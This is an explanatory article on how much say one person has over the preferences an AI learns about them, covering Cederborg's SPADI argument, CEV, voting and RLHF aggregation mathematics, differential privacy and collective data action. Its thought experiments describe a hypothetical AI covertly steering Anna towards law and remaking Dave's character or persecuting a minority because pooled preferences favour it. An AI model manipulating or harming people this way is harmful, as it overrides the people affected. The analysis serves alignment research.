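# Individual influence over the preferences an AI learns about a specific person

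## What it means for an AI to adopt a preference about a person

Individual influence over learned preferences is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems goals that people would want them to have. The problem arises when an AI draws its goals from many people at once. People want things for and from each other as well as for themselves. For example, parents want their children to marry, a tenant wants the man upstairs to stop playing the trumpet, and some believers want unbelievers to suffer. An AI that learns from all of them also learns these wishes, and may pursue one against the will of the person it concerns. Most of the direct writing on the problem comes from one researcher, Thomas Cederborg, who gives his research focus as "Alignment Target Analysis". Much of his case rests on thought experiments about systems that nobody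 has built.

### Learning goals from many people

A well-known problem with writing an AI's goals by hand is that any list leaves things out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, pointed out that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. An AI with ten commandments covering ten of them would disregard all the others, for instance by keeping people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The alternative is to have the AI infer what people value from what they say, what they choose or, in the most ambitious proposals, a detailed model of each person's mind.

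Companies that train language models already do a modest version of this. They ask many people which of two answers is better, fit a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs roughly as those people would, and use its scores to train the language model. The thought experiments assume an AI that knows perfectly what every person wants. Cederborg makes this much stronger assumption so that bad measurement can't be blamed for whatever goes wrong.

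An alignment target is what an AI project is trying to make its AI want, as distinct from the methods for getting there. The distinction matters because a project can miss its target or hit a target that was a bad choice. Yudkowsky's example of a miss is an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. By contrast, Cederborg (2025) describes the work in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* roughly as asking what would happen if a given proposal succeeded exactly as planned.

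The proposals he examines are for a sovereign AI, a powerful AI that acts on its own goals without waiting for instructions. With an ordinary tool, a human still has to decide, case by case, whether to act on a wish about somebody else. A sovereign AI keeps pursuing whatever wishes about a person went into its goals, without a human making that decision each time.

Since people disagree, any such AI also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, goal or decision. Yudkowsky's later account of his ideas, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a small example in which two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, you bring that. Otherwise, you flip a coin to decide which person gets a kind they like, provided the other can tolerate it. A rule for billions of people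 must also deal with disagreement about how to settle disagreements, and somebody has to choose the rule before the AI can be said to do what "the group" wants.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Most of this discussion starts from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which extrapolates each person and then combines the results. Extrapolating someone means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. For example, if a friend asks you for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, you bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it after looking inside. The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes agree and otherwise holds back. On Arbital's account, if nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people differ on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from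 being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. In a later variant, which Cederborg calls Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV), a delegate for each person negotiates and votes.

The 2004 essay already includes an example of a wish about a named person, in which Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but his real motive is hatred, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition. Steve's protection at this step depends on what Fred would think after reflection. Steve's own objection counts only when the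 AI combines everyone's wishes, where it is one among billions.

### Knowing a preference and adopting it

A preference about a person is someone's wish about how that person lives, how others treat them, or how they turn out. Suppose Anna's mother would like her to become a lawyer, but Anna wants to play the cello.

An AI can know that Anna's mother wants her to become a lawyer without trying to bring that about. It can predict that her mother will be disappointed, warn Anna about it, or help her write a tactful letter home. An AI that adopts the mother's wish makes it one of its own goals. It might put law-school brochures in Anna's way or let news of an audition reach her a day late, without anyone having asked it to. Both AIs may have the same information about the family, but only the second counts Anna's becoming a lawyer as a better result.

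For one simple kind of aggregation rule it is easy to write this down. Let the AI maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities (numerical scores for how much each person likes an outcome):

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The mother's utility contains a term, m, that rises as Anna gets closer to a legal career. An AI that knows about m includes it in its model of the mother, but it has adopted m only if m also has a weight above zero in U, the utility function the AI maximises. A designer could remove m and keep the rest of the mother's utility, including her wishes for her own health and her garden. On this view, adoption comes in degrees, and a term with a very small weight may never change a decision.

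An AI that aims only at the mother's happiness may still push Anna towards the law as a means to that end, even though it has adopted no wish about Anna as such. This difference would probably not comfort Anna much. Cederborg avoids this complication in his own example by stipulating that the AI would gain nothing further from changing the person.

### Where a person could have a say, and how much

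Anna could have a say when the AI gathers its data, when the aggregation rule combines the preferences, or when the AI acts.

At the data stage, she can tell the AI about the cello, correct a mistake in what it believes about her, or perhaps refuse to take part. None of this removes her mother's wish, which the AI learns from her mother.

The aggregation rule could treat wishes about Anna differently from other wishes, for example by giving her own view extra weight or by ignoring her mother's wish unless Anna approves. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, suggested a rule of the second kind, with an exception for preferences that count as concern for the person's well-being.

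Designers could also leave the goal as it is and limit what the AI may do, for example by forbidding it to tamper with Anna's brain or read her letters. Research on "boundaries" or "membranes" around individuals takes a similar approach. Andrew Critch, quoted in *agent membranes and causal distance*, wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Cederborg (2024), in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, replies that a limit on actions can leave a clever AI with the same unwelcome goal and a reason to look for a way around it.

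How much say a person has is separate from where they have it, and four easily confused words need to be distinguished.

Influence means that a person's input can change the result. A tenant who casts one of forty votes on the colour of the stairwell has a little influence. Consent means that nothing goes ahead until the person says yes, so a surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating. A veto means that something goes ahead unless the person says no. A flatmate has a veto if she can strike names off the guest list for a party but can't add any, and everyone she leaves on the list is invited. Control over outcomes is stronger than any of these. Someone who picks a colour for her own bedroom and paints it controls how the room looks.

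Cederborg wants an alignment target to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He calls this feature Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). He sets no threshold for "meaningful" and accepts that many designs will be hard to classify, but he still considers the feature useful because other designs clearly lack it, and a designer can reject those.

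Cederborg asks that each person have influence over the preferences an AI adopts about them, rather than control over outcomes, and he uses a historical monument to explain why. Steve cares a great deal about how any AI treats this monument. An AI might treat it in a way that makes Steve wish there were no AI at all, without intending to hurt him. But other people may care just as deeply about the monument and want something else done with it, so no design can promise everyone the outcome they want. Influence over preferences about oneself avoids this conflict because each person's influence covers only the preferences about that person. However, Steve can have all the influence Cederborg asks for and still hate what happens to the monument.

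### The case of Dave

The argument's recurring example comes from *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. In it, an AI takes its goal entirely from a group of billions of people. One of them, Dave, likes cracking his knuckles and wants to remain the type of person who likes it. Everyone else wants him to stop being that type of person. Their wish is about Dave's character, so they would not be satisfied if he still enjoyed cracking his knuckles but did it only in private.

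The AI can modify Dave so that he no longer likes cracking his knuckles. The change would have no side effects that matter to anyone and would not be a step towards anything else. Nobody would think it violated Dave's rights.

To remove every other source of conflict, Cederborg has the group agree on everything else, including how much of the world's resources each person should get. They all agree that everyone feels equally strongly about the knuckle-cracking and that the will of the group is to stop it. Nobody, including Dave, has a relevant preference about how to settle such questions, such as a view about individual autonomy or about whether an AI should do what a group wants.

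### How the question arose

A version of this worry appears in Yudkowsky's original 2004 essay on CEV, in an exchange with Christian Rovner, who disliked the thought that CEV might coerce particular individuals. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted such people to have power over themselves only. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a starting point that allowed coercion, but he still would not build in individual rights. He argued that humanity could later move from a collective starting point to an individual one but not the reverse, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. The protection he could offer was a possible "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the whole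 project. Only the judge would hold this veto, so a person in Dave's position would have to hope that the judge took his side.

In a 2023 post, Cederborg argued that PCEV's bargaining procedure gives extra power to people who want others to suffer. He traced this to a more general flaw: an ordinary person, whom he calls Steve, has no meaningful influence over which preferences about Steve the AI adopts. Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page that year, crediting Cederborg and agreeing that the problem with the bargaining procedure was reason enough to drop the assumption from which PCEV's negotiations start. The note does not address whether each person needs a say over preferences about themselves.

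In September 2024 Cederborg applied the idea to protective boundaries, arguing that a boundary around Steve cannot reliably protect him unless it also covers the decision about which preferences concerning him the AI adopts. In his January 2025 post he argued at length for SPADI, which he had discussed before, and against all proposals for what he calls Group AI, which is any AI that can be described as doing what a group wants.

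Readers have questioned whether these are the right designs to worry about. A commenter on the 2025 post thought the first really capable systems would far more likely follow instructions, because such systems are easier to build and because their builders would rather have an AI aligned to their own goals than to everyone's. Cederborg answered that an instruction-following AI could be a stage on the way to a sovereign one. He could cite CEV as an example, since Arbital recommends building a limited AI first and CEV only afterwards. A reader who welcomed the 2023 post did not expect the final values of a real superintelligence to be anywhere near as clean and analysable as PCEV, and Cederborg's answer does not address that doubt.

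## Why one person's input counts for so little among many

Leverage is how much a result changes when one person's input changes. If forty tenants score a stairwell colour from 0 to 10 and the landlord uses the average, a tenant who raises her score from 0 to 10 moves the average by a quarter of a point. Among 8 billion people, the same change moves it by about a billionth of a point. A change that small won't alter an AI's choice between two options unless they are already almost tied. How often such near-ties occur depends on the rule used to aggregate the scores.

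### Adding up wishes

Suppose an AI maximises the plain sum of everyone's utilities. Dave's wish to stay the type of person who likes cracking his knuckles adds 1 to the sum if the AI leaves him alone. Each of the other 8 billion people has a wish of strength s that he should change. The AI changes Dave if

8,000,000,000 × s > 1

which happens once s is above about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. In money, if Dave would give a million dollars to keep his character, the others outbid him as soon as each would give more than an eightieth of a cent to change it. The AI isn't discounting Dave's wish, since it counts him exactly as it counts everyone else. In Cederborg's version of the case everyone feels equally strongly, so s is 1 and Dave loses by 8 billion to one.

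It is not obvious that many tiny wishes should outweigh Dave's loss. A utilitarian can accept this, because enough small satisfactions add up to more than his loss. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known counterexample in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him very painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Most people think they should free him at once, however large the audience. Scanlon argued that we should compare complaints one pair at a time. No single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's, and the viewers can't pool theirs.

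Scanlon's ban on adding up complaints also stops us from counting people whose complaints are equally serious. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, none of the five has a stronger complaint than the one, yet nearly everyone thinks the rescuer should save the five. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now calls the ban a mistake. He thinks reasons add up, but only if they are relevant to the decision. The television company may owe its viewers an uninterrupted match, which some may have paid for. Jones's agony cancels that obligation, so the viewers' reasons are no longer relevant and can't be added up. Their reasons do count when the company schedules routine maintenance, which it should do when few people are watching.

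Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, explains more fully how a reason can stop counting. His example is a stamp collector who needs $900 for a rare stamp and stands to inherit from his uncle. Most of us would say that the stamp gives him no reason to hasten his uncle's death, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. Zhang thinks that preventing minor headaches likewise gives us no reason to let somebody die. But a person's interest in avoiding paralysis of her legs still counts against another person's life, and enough such interests may outweigh it.

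Alex Voorhoeve's view, which Lazar explains and develops in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, offers a simpler test. We imagine that the person with less at stake has to make the choice herself. If she would have a duty to put up with a headache so that a stranger could live, then no one's headache counts against his life. She would have no duty to give up her legs to save him, so the loss of legs does count, and we may add up such losses across people. Weak wishes about Dave probably wouldn't count, because someone who is very slightly bothered by what he enjoys surely ought to put up with it if the alternative is altering his character.

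Critics doubt that these limits on aggregation can work as a general rule. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many of the proposed alternatives are themselves forms of aggregation, and that the rest work only for unusual cases at the margins of social life. Lazar considers risk a serious difficulty. Driving to the shop for popcorn carries a tiny chance of killing someone, and if enough people do it, someone will certainly die so that others can have popcorn. Anyone who holds that trivial benefits never outweigh a death has to explain why people may drive.

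A cut-off based on strength also makes the outcome change abruptly at the threshold. Suppose the AI ignores any wish less than a thousandth as strong as the one it opposes. If 8 billion people each have a wish 0.0009 times as strong as Dave's opposing one, the AI ignores them all. If their wishes are slightly stronger, at 0.0011 times his, the AI counts them all, and together they outweigh his by nearly 9 million to one.

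In Cederborg's own version, such a cut-off doesn't help Dave, since the opposing wishes are as strong as his. Scanlon's newer account might help him, because Scanlon thinks relevance also depends on how people are related and what they are deciding. Perhaps Dave doesn't have to take into account a stranger's intense desire that he have a different character. But Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance and that the question is broadly a moral one, so somebody would have to answer it before the AI could add up people's wishes.

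### Voting

If the AI settles questions by majority vote, one person's vote matters only when everyone else's votes tie. The simplest model, which *Asymptotic Analysis of Voting* (2012) uses, has all the others flip a fair coin. With n other voters (an even number), there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of votes. The share of those patterns that are ties is, for large n, roughly

P(tie) ≈ √(2/πn)

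If 8 billion people vote as if by flipping fair coins, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is about 9 in a million. That is surprisingly high, some 70,000 times as large as one in 8 billion, because billions of fair coins land extremely close to an even split. Even a slight bias makes the chance negligible. If each person votes against Dave with probability 0.51, the chance is multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^(n/2), where n is the number of voters. The result is about e^(−1.6 million), a decimal that begins with roughly 695,000 zeros.

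Neither number is a good forecast for a real election, because nobody knows the bias of the coin in advance. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the coin-flip model against American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, and the data contradicted it. The chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/n instead. We would expect this if we had no idea how a vote would go and every possible count for one side were equally likely, since only one of the n + 1 possible counts is a tie. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) estimated that a voter in the closest states had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election.

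Voting can still be worthwhile when the chance of deciding the election is this small. Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), briefly proves that in an open race this chance can't be much below 1/n, provided the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. He adds that the total value at stake grows with the number of people affected. If a better government would be worth $100 to each of n citizens, a vote with a 1/n chance of bringing it about has an expected value of about $100 to the citizens as a whole, whatever the size of the country.

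This reassurance doesn't apply to a vote about Dave. As the electorate grows, he still has as much to lose but less chance of preventing it. Giving more weight to the votes of people with more at stake would partly correct this, if someone could measure the stakes. In Cederborg's case, Dave has no chance of casting the deciding vote because everyone else is on the other side.

### Training on human comparisons

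Developers of language models mostly work with comparisons rather than votes or utilities. The standard way of training on them, through a reward model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To turn the choices of annotators, the people who compare the answers, into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, in which answer A, with score r(A), beats answer B with probability

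P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time, and if A is ahead by 1, it wins about 73% of the time. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

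Suppose 1,000 annotators compare an answer that urges Dave to give up his habit (A) with one that leaves him alone (B), and 900 prefer A. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 900/100, or 2.197. If one dissenter switches to A, the gap becomes ln(901/99), or 2.208. With the same 90% majority among 8 billion annotators, one such switch would raise the gap by a little over a billionth.

How much of the minority's view reaches the finished system depends on how strongly the last training step optimizes for reward. With one common form of the penalty, the odds of A over B in the trained model are the original odds multiplied by e^(gap/λ), where gap is the difference between the rewards for A and B and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model started at even odds, then with λ = 1 it chooses A nine times out of ten, as the annotators did. With λ = 0.1, the odds are 9¹⁰, or about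 3.5 billion to one. So a hundred dissenters out of a thousand can clearly affect the reward model and still have practically no effect on what the language model writes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there are more than two answers, fitting these scores to pooled comparisons ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals. The scores follow this ranking because the fitting procedure matches each answer's predicted average win rate to the rate in the data, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate. The result holds for an idealised reward model that can give any score to any answer, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up.

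The Borda count does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather see something other than information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they see it and the other 20% gain a full point. Including the information would make users better off by 0.16 on average, but 80% of them would pick the answer without it. Under plain addition, Dave could win by caring far more than everyone else, but caring more doesn't help him if the training data consist only of which answer people picked.

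The rule also rewards some kinds of lying. Suppose three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats B by three to two, but training gives B the highest score because B wins an average of 70% of its comparisons (40% against A and 100% against C), while A wins 60% against each rival. If two of A's three supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 50% and A comes out on top. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive to misreport among the weaknesses of RLHF. In a large pool, one annotator who lies has about as little influence as one who answers honestly, so misreporting mostly helps people who can organise.

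Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average well-being can be lost under RLHF, which they describe as fitting the utility function of a "mythical user" to the choices of many different people. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility RLHF delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that people may get only a quarter of what was possible. Each person in their model has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β multiplies the difference in utility. When β is large, people almost always pick the answer they like better, even if only slightly, so their choices hardly reveal how much they care.

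Gölz and colleagues show that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. For β = 5, their exact bound is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only around 40% of the available average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF that looks for a way of answering that no other beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this bound. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β, even when the model can move any distance from the original. If the model has to stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing the pairs to compare.

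These results make a good case against the standard method, but a better one wouldn't necessarily help Dave. A method with a perfect distortion of 1 maximises average utility, which is the rule under which he lost to an eightieth of a cent. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the idea from the whole population to groups within it, which could help a minority large enough to form a group. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a spread of possible scores for each answer, so that a developer can see where people disagree. Their method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in real training data that mixed ratings for the two. Such a spread would clearly show a 900 to 100 split, but not one dissenter among 8 billion.

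A more radical response is to stop aggregating preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes many different AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people concerned have agreed on. A norm against assistants reshaping one person's character to please others would protect Dave without counting anyone's wishes about him. But people would first have to agree on the norm, and unless agreement requires Dave's own assent, his view is again only one among many.

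### Who the annotators are

In the example above, all 1,000 annotators judged the same pair of answers. In practice, annotators judge many different pairs, and few of them, if any, will see an answer about a particular private person. Suppose three do, and they split two to one against Dave. The gap is then 0.693 in favour of changing him. If one of the two who voted against him switches, the gap becomes 0.693 in favour of leaving him alone. A real reward model also draws on similar comparisons about other people, so a single switch would have a smaller effect. Still, one person's influence depends on how many people give input on a particular question, and it may be large when the question is obscure.

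Dave is unlikely to be an annotator. If a company drew 1,000 annotators at random from the world's population, his chance of being chosen would be 1 in 8 million. Unless he is chosen, he has no influence over the scores, though a former colleague with a grudge may have a good deal if they are an annotator.

### Privacy as a cap on leverage

Some developers limit each person's leverage on purpose. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that nobody can learn much from a result about whether a particular person's data went into it. Take two datasets that differ only in one person's records. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

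P(result in S, with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without it)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. To achieve this, engineers typically limit how far any one person's records can push the model and then add enough random noise to hide the remaining effect. A smaller ε means more privacy.

A smaller ε also means less influence. Suppose ε is 0.1, and that without Dave's data there is a 10% chance that the trained AI will leave him alone. However strongly his data favor leaving him alone, they can raise this chance to only about 11%. The limit that stops a snoop from working out what Dave told the AI also stops his data from having much effect on it. Someone who mainly wants secrecy should ask for a small ε, and someone who wants influence over the AI's preferences about them should ask for a large one, at least for that part of the data.

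The guarantee covers only the records Dave supplies, not what other people say about him. If 8 billion people tell the AI that they want him to change, their wishes remain in the data whether or not his own records do. For a group of k people acting together, the limit loosens to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and a hundred people, that is a factor of about 22,000, which is too loose to constrain much.

### Withholding data

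Since his data do so little for him, Dave might decide to keep them to himself. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) explains why this often fails. The American retailer Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few had effectively told it by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts studied what those women bought and looked for the same pattern in everyone else's purchases. Target could then infer that a customer was probably pregnant, even if she had never mentioned it, because other women had shared their data.

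Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way a few people who agree to share their information can expose a majority who didn't. One person's refusal makes less difference as the people who consent become more representative of everyone else. If an AI has learned how people with Dave's job, friends and shopping habits tend to feel about cracking their knuckles, it can make a good guess about how Dave feels without asking him.

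Refusing to contribute can make matters worse when the preferences are about the person refusing. If Dave stays silent, his wish to stay as he is drops out of the sum, and it was the only preference on his side. Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent but object to treating it as the only safeguard. They compare data collection with medicine, where a patient signs a consent form only after other experts have judged the risks acceptable.

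### What organised groups can do

People who act together can change what a model learns much more than the same people acting separately. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues formalized this idea in 2023 as algorithmic collective action. According to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), they modelled a single group and studied how large it had to be to change what a system learns, in theory and in experiments with language models that classify text.

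A small group can influence what a system learns by using a phrase that nobody else uses. Suppose a hundred people out of a million add the same odd phrase to their profiles and make sure that each of those profiles is labeled "skilled". Their profiles are only 0.01% of the data but 100% of the data that contain the phrase, so a system that learns from examples will probably conclude that the phrase goes with skill. Dave's friends could try something similar by flooding the data with kind remarks about Dave and his knuckles.

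A person's opponents could also organise, and later work has studied what happens when groups compete. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* points out that a group's effect may depend on its members' history with the system as well as on their number. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) models several groups that each try to attach their own signal to an outcome, sometimes the same one. Poor coordination also weakens a group's effect. In the experiments of *Sync or Sink* (2025), mistakes in the labels did more damage than other mistakes, and organisers may do better with a small, well-trained group than with a large, careless one. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which studies groups that face a differentially private system, mentions the older problem of free-riding. Because each member's contribution makes little difference, each is tempted to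 leave the work to the rest.

A union or a patients' association could realistically use these methods. They are less useful to someone like Dave, who has no allies, and a hostile group could also use them against him.

### Why decisions about oneself might differ

These calculations don't show that Dave has been treated unjustly. We normally expect each person to have little influence over a collective decision, and we usually want it that way. In a city of a million people, each resident has about a millionth of the say over where a new tram line goes, and anyone with much more would have too much power over their neighbours. A defender of pooled goals can point out that Dave has the same share as everyone else, and that he also has a share in every decision about the other 8 billion people.

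But this equality doesn't determine which decisions to pool. Suppose there are n people and one question about each person's character. If everybody votes on every question, each person has 1/n of the say on n questions, which adds up to one whole say. If each person decides only the question about themselves, each again has one whole say. Both arrangements treat people equally, so we need another reason to choose between them. With a tram line there is no such choice, because the city is deciding on a single route that belongs to nobody in particular.

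Scanlon suggests a reason in a recent paper, though he is discussing body parts, not AI. Grey has an organ that would give White many more years of life than Grey would lose without it. Most people think Grey may keep it. Scanlon says we should compare life under each rule instead of adding up the years in this one case. If people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would gain more from it, everyone would lose the security of controlling their own body. White couldn't count on his extra years either, since he would have to pass the organ on as soon as someone with a greater need came along. Scanlon adds that reasonable people could prefer either rule for themselves, and that their wish to make that choice is a further reason not to impose the more demanding one.

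The same could be true of a person's character. If an AI may remake anyone when enough other people want it to, nobody's character is secure, and those who vote against Dave today could be next. The argument is weaker if the others know that they will never be in his place, because they then give up none of their own security by having him changed. In Cederborg's example they may well know this, since they agree about everything except Dave's knuckles.

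## Three ways of combining preferences, and whom each puts at risk

Dave loses under almost any aggregation rule because everyone else is against him. When opinion is more evenly split, the winner depends much more on the rule. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg looks at a majority rule, a sum of rescaled utilities and a parliament of delegates, and asks what sort of person would gain too much power over the AI under each. As before, he assumes that the AI knows exactly what everyone wants.

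### A united majority

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose nine friends are choosing a restaurant. Four rank Thai over Italian over burgers, three rank burgers over Italian over Thai, and two put Italian first. Italian beats Thai by five to four and burgers by six to three, so it is the Condorcet winner even though it has the fewest first choices. There may be no Condorcet winner, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A voting rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. The criterion is appealing because it rules out choices that most people would swap for the Condorcet winner. Tarsney (2019) proposes a Condorcet method even for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory to follow, treating the theories as the voters.

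Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that uses a rule of this kind to set its goal from the preferences of billions of people. 51% of them agree about everything and would slightly prefer, other things being equal, that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. In a world of 8 billion, that outcome beats any alternative by at least 4.08 billion votes to 3.92 billion, so the AI brings it about. How strongly people feel doesn't affect the result. If each member of the majority gains 0.01 from the persecution and each victim loses 1,000, then for every hundred people the gains total 0.51 and the losses 49,000, but the vote is still 51 to 49.

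Letting the AI choose at random among outcomes doesn't protect the 49%. Scott Garrabrant has proposed a version of the criterion in which the options are lotteries, such as a 60% chance of one outcome and a 40% chance of another. But for everyone in the majority, any lottery that might spare the 49% is slightly worse than guaranteed persecution, so they vote it down.

Cederborg argues that this isn't a problem in ordinary politics because persecution also puts the persecutors at risk. Voting theorists developed the Condorcet criterion for electing people to offices with limited powers, in countries with formal and informal checks on what the winners can do. Nobody in such a country can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without loss or risk. Suppose the policy carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a civil war in which each member of the majority would lose 100. The expected loss is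 0.1, ten times the 0.01 they would gain, so they reject the policy. A sufficiently powerful AI could carry it out with no chance of a revolt, so even a gain of 0.01 would be reason enough to vote for it. If Cederborg is right, small and weak minorities have less protection in ordinary politics too, because they can't inflict serious losses on their persecutors.

The weakest assumption in the example is that 51% of people agree about everything. If a few of them cared more about something else, such as a larger share of the world's resources, the minority could offer it to them in exchange for peace. Two defectors in every hundred people would be enough, because the new alliance would outvote the rest 51 to 49. Cederborg suggests that united majorities might matter more with a clever AI and extrapolated voters than they do today, especially if many people want to share the majority's values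 for their own sake. This is possible, but he gives no evidence that it is likely.

Defenders of CEV can also reply that it gives weight to strong preferences, unlike a simple majority vote. Arbital gives the example of a vegan, who wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This works only if the rule takes account of how strongly people feel.

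### Rescaled utilities

An AI can't meaningfully add up people's utilities until it has put them on a common scale. Alice's choices between coffee and tea and her neighbour's choices between beer and vodka don't show which of them cares more. The simplest solution is to score each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this zero-one rule gives too much weight to views that sort everything into two groups. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. On the zero-one scale, the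 lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so even her 1% confidence is enough to rule out the lie.

They prefer to rescale utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, to give every theory or person an "equal say". Variance measures how spread out a person's utilities are, as the average squared distance from their mean. The paper is mostly about moral theories, but they think the arguments matter for comparisons between people too.

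Cederborg tests the method on a man called Bob, who gives the top score to exactly one option and the bottom score to all the others. Suppose there are K options, all with equal weight, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. His mean is 1/K, and the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

variance = 1/K − 1/K² = (K − 1)/K²

To bring this to 1, the AI divides Bob's utilities by the square root of the variance, √(K − 1)/K. His favourite is then ahead of every other option by

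K/√(K − 1) ≈ √K

Now suppose that everyone else values half the options at 1 and the other half at 0. These values have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4, so the AI divides them by their standard deviation, 1/2, and the gap between a good option and a bad one becomes 2.

With 100 options, Bob's favourite is ahead by 10.05 on his scale. If five other people all consider it a bad option, and they all like some alternative, they lose 10 between them when Bob gets his way. So Bob outvotes five people. Against N opponents, he wins once √K is greater than 2N, or

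K > 4N²

For 8 billion opponents, 4 × (8 × 10⁹)² is about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Sixty-eight independent yes-or-no questions about how to arrange the world are enough to produce more than that.

Bob's preferences seem less strange if we think about what a very powerful AI would be deciding. Cederborg says the only decision that matters to Bob is which successor AI to build. Bob wants one exact design, in full control as soon as possible, and considers everything else worthless. An ordinary person would rate vast numbers of designs close to the best and vast numbers close to the worst. If Steve's ideal is a world full of pleasant lives, he won't mind much if the AI slightly changes who lives them and where. This tolerance spreads his utility over many options, so the rescaling leaves him with a small gap between good and bad.

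Someone much less extreme than Bob also gets a lot of power. If a person values a fraction f of the options at 1 and the rest at 0, the gap between the two values after rescaling is 1/√(f(1 − f)). When f is one in a trillion, the gap is about a million, so this person counts for as much as 500,000 people who like half of the options. The rule shifts power from people who would be happy in many different worlds to people who are hard to please.

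Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider two similar methods, and Cederborg says Bob wins under both. If the AI equalises the average distance from the median option, Bob's lead is about K instead of √K, and he needs only 16 billion options to beat 8 billion opponents. If it equalises the average difference between two options, he needs 32 billion.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by its prior probability, the credence somebody gives it before learning anything about the world, rather than simply counting options. If Bob's favourite has prior probability p, its lead is about 1/√p. If p is one in a million, Bob outvotes only 500 people, and to outvote 8 billion he needs p to be below about 4 × 10⁻²¹. A prior concentrated on a few options would therefore limit his influence. But Bob wants one exact design out of a vast number, and it is hard to see why a reasonable prior would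 give that design much weight. People also have different priors, so somebody would have to choose a single prior for everyone.

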